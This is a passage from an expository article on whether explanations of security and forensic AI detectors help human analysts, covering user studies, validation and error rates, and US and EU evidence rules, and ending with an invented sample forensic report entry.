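None of the 13 participants recognised the false alarm when shown all the features, but seven did when shown the selected features. This agrees with the interviews, in which analysts complained about too much detail. But SHAP values appeared in all three conditions, so the experiment compares a short explanation with a long one and cannot show whether either is better than none. It also cannot show whether the SHAP values or the features themselves misled people about the false alarms.

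Only one participant had ever used an intrusion detection system. The third condition always came last, when participants may have been tired, and it used the same four alerts for everyone. Singh and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with professional analysts, who might make better use of the option to choose their own features.

### A score without an explanation

In an experiment on deepfake videos that Groh and colleagues published in 2022, participants judged the same videos with and without a detector's prediction, which they saw only as a score. Guo, Wu and colleagues later reanalysed the data to find out how much of the available information people used (*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, 2025).

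Their measure is how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only one set of judgements. Zero means the judgements are no more useful than knowing how common fakes are. The maximum is what the ideal decision-maker could achieve with everything in the analysis: people's judgements, the detector's predictions and seven labelled features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The detector's predictions alone scored about 65% of the maximum, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements scored about 30%.

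The score therefore helped, but people used less than half of the information they had. The percentages depend on the seven features, which are a crude substitute for the videos. The analysis also suggests that an explanation might have improved people's judgements by pointing out a flickering face, a clue they had not fully used.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance in ten datasets, which included these deepfakes as well as medical images, online reviews and news headlines. The AI correctly disagreed with the person's own judgement in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13%, the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. At these rates, people would reject about 139 correct answers and accept about 26 wrong ones in every 1,000 cases, so under-reliance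 led to more errors than over-reliance. People may follow advice more readily, however, if they see it before forming a view.

The AI was right 77% of the time, so an explanation that only made people more likely to follow it would have raised accuracy in most of these datasets. Like explanation A in the invented example, such an explanation would look useful on average but do harm wherever the AI was unreliable.

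Berger and colleagues propose an alternative to explanations that does not require anyone to evaluate the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. The researchers simulated this procedure by recombining recorded judgements. It was more accurate than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. None of the comparisons concerned forged media, but the procedure may do poorly on realistic fakes, because the three in which it was less accurate came from a task where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

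### Adding a heat map

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a heat map helps people recognise generated faces. In the main experiment, 1,260 people recruited online each judged 18 faces alone and then 18 others with help. About a third saw only the detector's verdict, about a third saw only a heat map, and the rest saw both. The heat maps were class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. A looping animation showed the maps from ten versions of the detector in turn.

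| What people saw | Average accuracy | *p*-value for the change from unaided judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 56% | – |
| Face and verdict | 59% | 0.011 |
| Face and heat map | 56% | 0.315 |
| Face, verdict and heat map | 56% | 0.369 |

The verdict alone helped slightly, but the heat map did not help, with or without the verdict. People agreed with the detector more often when they saw both than when they saw only the verdict. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the map gave people unwarranted confidence in the detector. This would be over-reliance, but they do not give the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts needed to confirm it.

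The experiment contains all three necessary conditions, but it is a weak test of what a good explanation could do. The two kinds of detector were right on only about 50% and 60% of the faces. Since two-thirds of the faces were generated, a person who called every face generated would have been right 67% of the time, more often than either detector or any group of participants. Participants always judged the unaided faces first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with the aided ones. The paper compares each kind of help with unaided judgement but does not directly test the verdict alone against the verdict with a map, so the three-point difference between them could partly be chance.

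Some detectors had been trained using areas that people had marked as suspicious, and their maps resembled people's markings more closely. These more plausible maps did not improve accuracy either, which counts against the idea that the other maps failed because they looked strange.

In a follow-up with about 50 people in each group, the researchers showed no heat maps and replaced the detector with artificial verdicts that were right 90% of the time. Participants' accuracy reached 63%, or 65% when they were told how reliable the verdicts were. They agreed with fewer than two-thirds of the verdicts, although accepting all of them would have given 90% accuracy. With a detector this accurate, a heat map that helped people recognise when to believe it could have improved their decisions much more.

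The obvious next experiment with professional examiners is to combine an accurate detector with maps that have passed a removal test against random regions. None of the studies described here compares how security analysts perform unaided, with a score, and with both a score and an explanation.

### Poor explanations or the wrong question

One possible reason for these weak results is that the explanations were poor. Boyd and colleagues did not test whether their maps were faithful, and Biswas's results on Grad-CAM suggest that maps become less faithful as a detector becomes less accurate. If so, better detectors and better explanation methods should produce explanations that help.

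The other possibility is that the explanations gave analysts information they were not looking for. An attribution shows why the detector gave its verdict, but an analyst wants to know whether the event is an attack and what to do about it. This possibility fits the pilot deployment better. Analysts did not open most of the explanations, so explanation quality can hardly have been the main problem.

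An experiment on estimating house prices supports the second reading, although the task is far from security work. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, then revise their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the six features, so the model could use information that people could not interpret. With the prediction alone, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP values made no difference; the error fell by 5.88 points.

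A third version also highlighted the features through which the model had most to add to people's own judgement, and the error fell by 6.94 points. To find these features, the researchers kept the Shapley formula but replaced the model's score *v*(*S*) with

*v*(*S*) = *R*(person's judgement and prediction from *S*) − *R*(person's judgement alone)

Here *R* is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker with that information. In the toy Android detector, SHAP assigns 0.50 to sending text messages and 0.40 to reading the phone's ID. An analyst who already distrusts every app that sends texts learns little from the 0.50. The new formula would give more weight to reading the phone's ID if that behavior helped identify malware and the analyst tended to overlook it.

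Highlighting did not help with a second model, which was about as accurate but lacked the two disguised features. With highlighting, the error fell by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across all three displays for that model. The method also needs a record of people's unaided judgements on cases with known answers. A security team could collect one by asking analysts to record a verdict on some alerts before they see the score.

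A single trial could separate the two readings by varying both the explanation and the context. Half the participants would see explanations that had passed a faithfulness test on the same cases, and half would see detector-blind ones. Some people in each half would also see the context analysts ask for, such as who uses the machine and whether the address has appeared in earlier attacks. If faithful explanations led to better decisions than detector-blind ones, poor explanations would be a likely cause of the earlier failures. If the two did equally well and the context raised accuracy, the explanations probably didn't address the analysts' question. Faithful explanations might also help only when people have the context to interpret them.

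Developers do need to know which features a detector relies on, so explanations need a different test for them. Researchers could plant known shortcuts in several detectors and count how many of these shortcuts developers find with and without explanations. It is encouraging that explanations helped expose the flaws involving JavaScript counts in Mimicus+ and byte 49 in the VPN detector, but no comparison group looked for the same flaws without an explanation.

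The number of judgements limits how small an improvement these trials can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 56% to 59%, each group would need about 4,300 judgements, even if they were all independent. A team of 11 analysts would need to judge more than 1,100 cases each to fill three such groups. Detecting an improvement from 65% to 80% would take only about 140 judgements per group. A single team can therefore test for a large benefit, but several teams would have to pool their results to find a small one.

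## Using an explanation in a forensic report or in court

An analyst can ignore an explanation that doesn't help, but once an examiner puts one in a forensic report, the other side can challenge it. An examiner who has used a detector may need to supply both validation, which measures how often the detector is wrong on material like the item in the case, and an explanation of why the detector gave this item its verdict.

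### Why a court needs validation

A detector's error rates determine how much its verdict should change a court's view. Suppose that, in tests on recordings like the disputed one, a detector flags 90% of fake recordings and 2% of genuine ones. A "fake" verdict is then 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 times as likely for a fake recording as for a genuine one. If the other evidence puts the odds of forgery at 1 to 99, the verdict raises them to 45 to 99, a probability of about 31%. This calculation requires both rates, and a heat map changes none of the numbers in it.

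Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, defend this priority with a position they call computational reliabilism. On this view, nobody can fully understand how such algorithms reach their conclusions, but people can be justified in believing an output if they have grounds to think the system reliable. The paper divides these grounds into technical, scientific and societal ones. The technical grounds include validating the algorithm by itself, validating its use in a forensic setting, and validating it based on the particular case. The paper concludes that the grounds are good enough for comparing voices and faces, partly because scientists already know that both carry identifying information.

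Deepfake detectors have weaker scientific support, since no theory guarantees that every generator leaves a trace. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the drafting committee for the US federal evidence rules in October 2026 that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. That is a prediction, but generators change quickly, so a deepfake detector's error rate should be reported with the test date and a list of the generators tested.

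### What an explanation can add

An error rate is an average, and the detector may do much worse on the group that the disputed item belongs to. Suppose the detector in the example treats a long opening silence as a sign that a recording is genuine, which would have worked in ASVspoof 2019. If 4% of the genuine test recordings lack that silence and the detector wrongly flags 40% of those, they account for 1.6 of the 2 percentage points of false alarms. The false-alarm rate for all other genuine recordings is only about 0.4%. If someone has trimmed the silence from a disputed recording, a "fake" verdict is therefore only 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording, instead of 45 times, assuming that the detector catches trimmed fakes as often as others.

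A faithful explanation that highlighted the opening of the recording would alert the examiner to this problem and show which further validation the case needs. The examiner could get the 40% figure only by testing the detector on trimmed recordings.

*Towards a unified XAI-based framework for digital forensic investigations* (Khalid, Iqbal and Fung, 2024) describes an experiment in which checking a classifier with LIME exposed a fault. Hall and colleagues trained a classifier to find target images and videos on 23 copies of computer disks. They embedded a 16-digit code in each target for the classifier to find, but LIME showed that the image classifier was using other features, which measuring its accuracy on the same disks would not have revealed.

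Grant (2023) similarly concludes that evidence in forensic linguistics often requires rich explanations as well as validated methods. An expert in that field may have to attribute a text to an author or establish what an unfamiliar term means.

Garrett and Rudin (2024) go further and dispute that black-box systems perform better. They want the criminal justice system to use "glass box" models that people can read directly. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025) reports that they call for national and local regulation to ensure this. Their argument is strong where the evidence consists of readable features, such as app permissions or flow records, but harder to apply to raw images and sound. But if a readable model is equally accurate on the material in dispute, an examiner has little reason to choose a network that needs a post-hoc explanation.

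### Frameworks for digital forensics

Khalid and colleagues also propose a general procedure with three modules: collecting forensic data, training and testing a model, and explaining its predictions with tools such as LIME and SHAP. A person checks the results at each stage, and the explanations should be clear to a layperson. A removal test would fit naturally in the third module.

Alam and Altiparmak extend explanation to every phase of an investigation. They define explainable forensics as techniques that let the people involved understand and trust the AI system. Trust alone is a poor goal because people may rely on the system too much.

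*Explainable AI for Document Fraud Detection in Digital Forensics Using Patch-Aggregated SHAP* (Lee, Karabiyik and Rogers, 2026) describes a display designed partly for legal professionals. The display explains the verdicts of a convolutional network trained to recognise forged identity documents. It combines SHAP values into patches and shows evidence for and against the verdict separately. An expert can point to a patch more easily than to scattered pixels, but combining the values does not make them more faithful to the network. The documents were synthetic, so an examiner would need new error rates for real ones.

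### Accurate models with unstable explanations

In source-camera identification, a related forensic task, an examiner tries to establish which camera recorded a video. Small manufacturing differences give each camera's sensor its own noise pattern, which stays the same whatever the camera films. *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain* (Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac, 2026) examined two leading models for this task. It assessed the quality of the explanations, whether the most influential regions stayed in the same places, and whether those regions depended on what the video showed.

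Both models were accurate, but their explanations were spatially unstable and varied with the content of the video. Veksler and colleagues consider this a concern for forensic reliability, because a model that identifies cameras should not respond to what was filmed.

One possible cause is that the models had partly learned the scenes, perhaps because each camera in the training data had filmed different places. Mostafa, Perez-Gonzalez and Masciopinto (2025), in *Exploring the Pitfalls of Black Boxes in Media Forensics*, warn that researchers who build deep models for the same task often fail to address biases in their experimental setup. But a faithful explanation of a sound model could also vary with content, since sensor noise is easier to measure in bright, smooth areas than in dark or detailed ones. The explanation method itself may also be unstable. Filming the same scenes with every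 camera would help show whether a model had learned scenes, because it would then lose accuracy on these videos, while a model that had learned sensor noise would not.

### What US federal courts require

Federal courts admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the version in force since December 2023, the side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case (Garrett, 2024, *AI Due Process and Scientific Evidence*).

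Judges assess reliability with the help of five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court decision of 1993:

- whether the technique is testable and someone has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

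The Court intended these five factors as a flexible guide, so a technique need not satisfy all of them. Validation directly addresses the factors on testing and error rates, and none of the five requires an attribution. *Evaluating the use of AI in digital evidence and courtroom admissibility*, guidance from Magnet Forensics, a company that sells forensic software, advises examiners to explain the process at a high level and state that it produced an accurate result. Such an explanation covers how the tool works in general, not why it gave a particular verdict.

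An examiner who presents an attribution, such as "the detector flagged this recording because of its first half second," is giving a second expert opinion, this one about the detector, and Rule 702 applies to it too. Opposing counsel can ask for the explanation method's error rate, which nobody has established for most methods. They can also ask what standard governs the choice of reference input, and no such standard exists. A removal test on the disputed item is the best answer available.

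Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but not a technician who only runs the tool and submits its output. Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap by applying the same reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It is not in force. The advisory committee released it for public comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to move it forward. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) includes a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. The committee wanted technology experts to examine that draft before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as slowly moving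 towards shelving the whole project.

The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reported that, in an earlier discussion, Judge Sullivan said a system nobody can explain may be reliable but does not fit the traditional Daubert analysis. Under the committee's draft note, courts should usually exclude such a system's output, but the party offering it could overcome the problem if an expert described how developers had trained the system and validation studies showed a low error rate. Validation can therefore make up for a missing explanation, but nothing in the draft allows the reverse.

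The draft note also suggests that the judge consider whether the validation resembled the case at hand, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works. An attribution might be part of that information, but the draft does not require one.

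A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers claims that evidence is a deepfake. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the item with generative AI. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Furman reports that the committee sees no present need for this rule because courts have faced few such disputes. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey (45% of those asked), only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a recording or picture as a deepfake.

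Brinsa lists eight kinds of fact that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, suggested could support a challenge. They include odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who had held the file. The list does not include a detector's score, so an examiner should investigate the file's history as well as run a detector.

### What the EU AI Act requires

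The EU AI Act leaves the admissibility of evidence largely to national law. Its Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use it to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. A forgery detector in a police laboratory may well fit this description, though this is arguable because the European Commission's original 2021 proposal listed police detection of deepfakes separately and the final law does not. A malware detector that a company uses only to protect its own network falls outside this category.

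Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A developer could use attributions to help meet the requirements on interpretation, but none of these articles makes attributions mandatory.

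Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. If an authority bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, people seriously affected by it can ask for a clear account of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, subject to exceptions in EU or national law. A heat map explaining the detector's score would not be enough, because it doesn't show how the authority used the score. A statement that prosecutors had relied on the score and on two witnesses would be closer to what the article requires.

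The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the evaluation of evidence (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze compares the Act with US standards and argues that the law has not kept pace with forensic AI.

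### A sample report entry

The entry below concerns an invented photograph that a detector has flagged as edited. All the figures are invented too.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and verdict | Photograph 14, a JPEG received through a messaging app. Score 0.93, threshold 0.80, flagged as edited. |
| Detector | Detector X, version 3.2. The appendix identifies the exact file of weights. |
| Error rate on comparable files | In September 2026, on photographs sent through the same app, the detector flagged 36 of 2,000 genuine ones (1.8%, 95% interval 1.3% to 2.5%) and 840 of 1,000 edited ones (84%). The appendix lists the editing tools. |
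| Explanation method | RISE with 4,000 random masks on a grid of 14 by 14 squares. Hidden areas blurred. |
| Removal test | Filling the ten highest-ranked squares with the colours of neighbouring pixels lowered the raw score from 2.6 to 0.9. The threshold is 1.4 on this scale. The same treatment of 200 random connected groups of ten squares lowered the score by 0.4 on average and by 1.1 at most. |
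| Repeat runs | Five runs with new random masks had on average eight of their top ten squares in common. Copies saved as WebP and as a smaller JPEG scored 0.91 and 0.88, both above the threshold. |
| Limits | The map shows which areas this detector's score depended on. It does not show that anyone edited those areas, and it is not further evidence that the photograph is fake. |

The error rates determine how much weight the verdict deserves. The detector is about 47 times (0.84 / 0.018) as likely to flag an edited photograph as a genuine one, and the examiner should report that ratio. Readers can easily mistake the score of 0.93 for the probability that the photograph was edited, which also depends on the other evidence in the case.

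The removal test supports the narrower claim that the detector would not have flagged the photograph without the highlighted squares. Removing any of the 200 random groups of squares left the verdict unchanged. The test also fills the removed squares differently from the method that produced the map, and the copies in other formats help check whether the detector relied on the file format.

If many of the random groups had lowered the score as much as the highlighted squares did, the examiner should leave the map out and state that the test found no region that mattered more than others. This would not change the detector's verdict or error rates. The report should also name every explanation method the examiner tried, because someone who tries ten and shows only the best may be presenting a lucky result. The opposing expert can repeat the test if the examiner keeps the random seeds and all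 altered copies on file.
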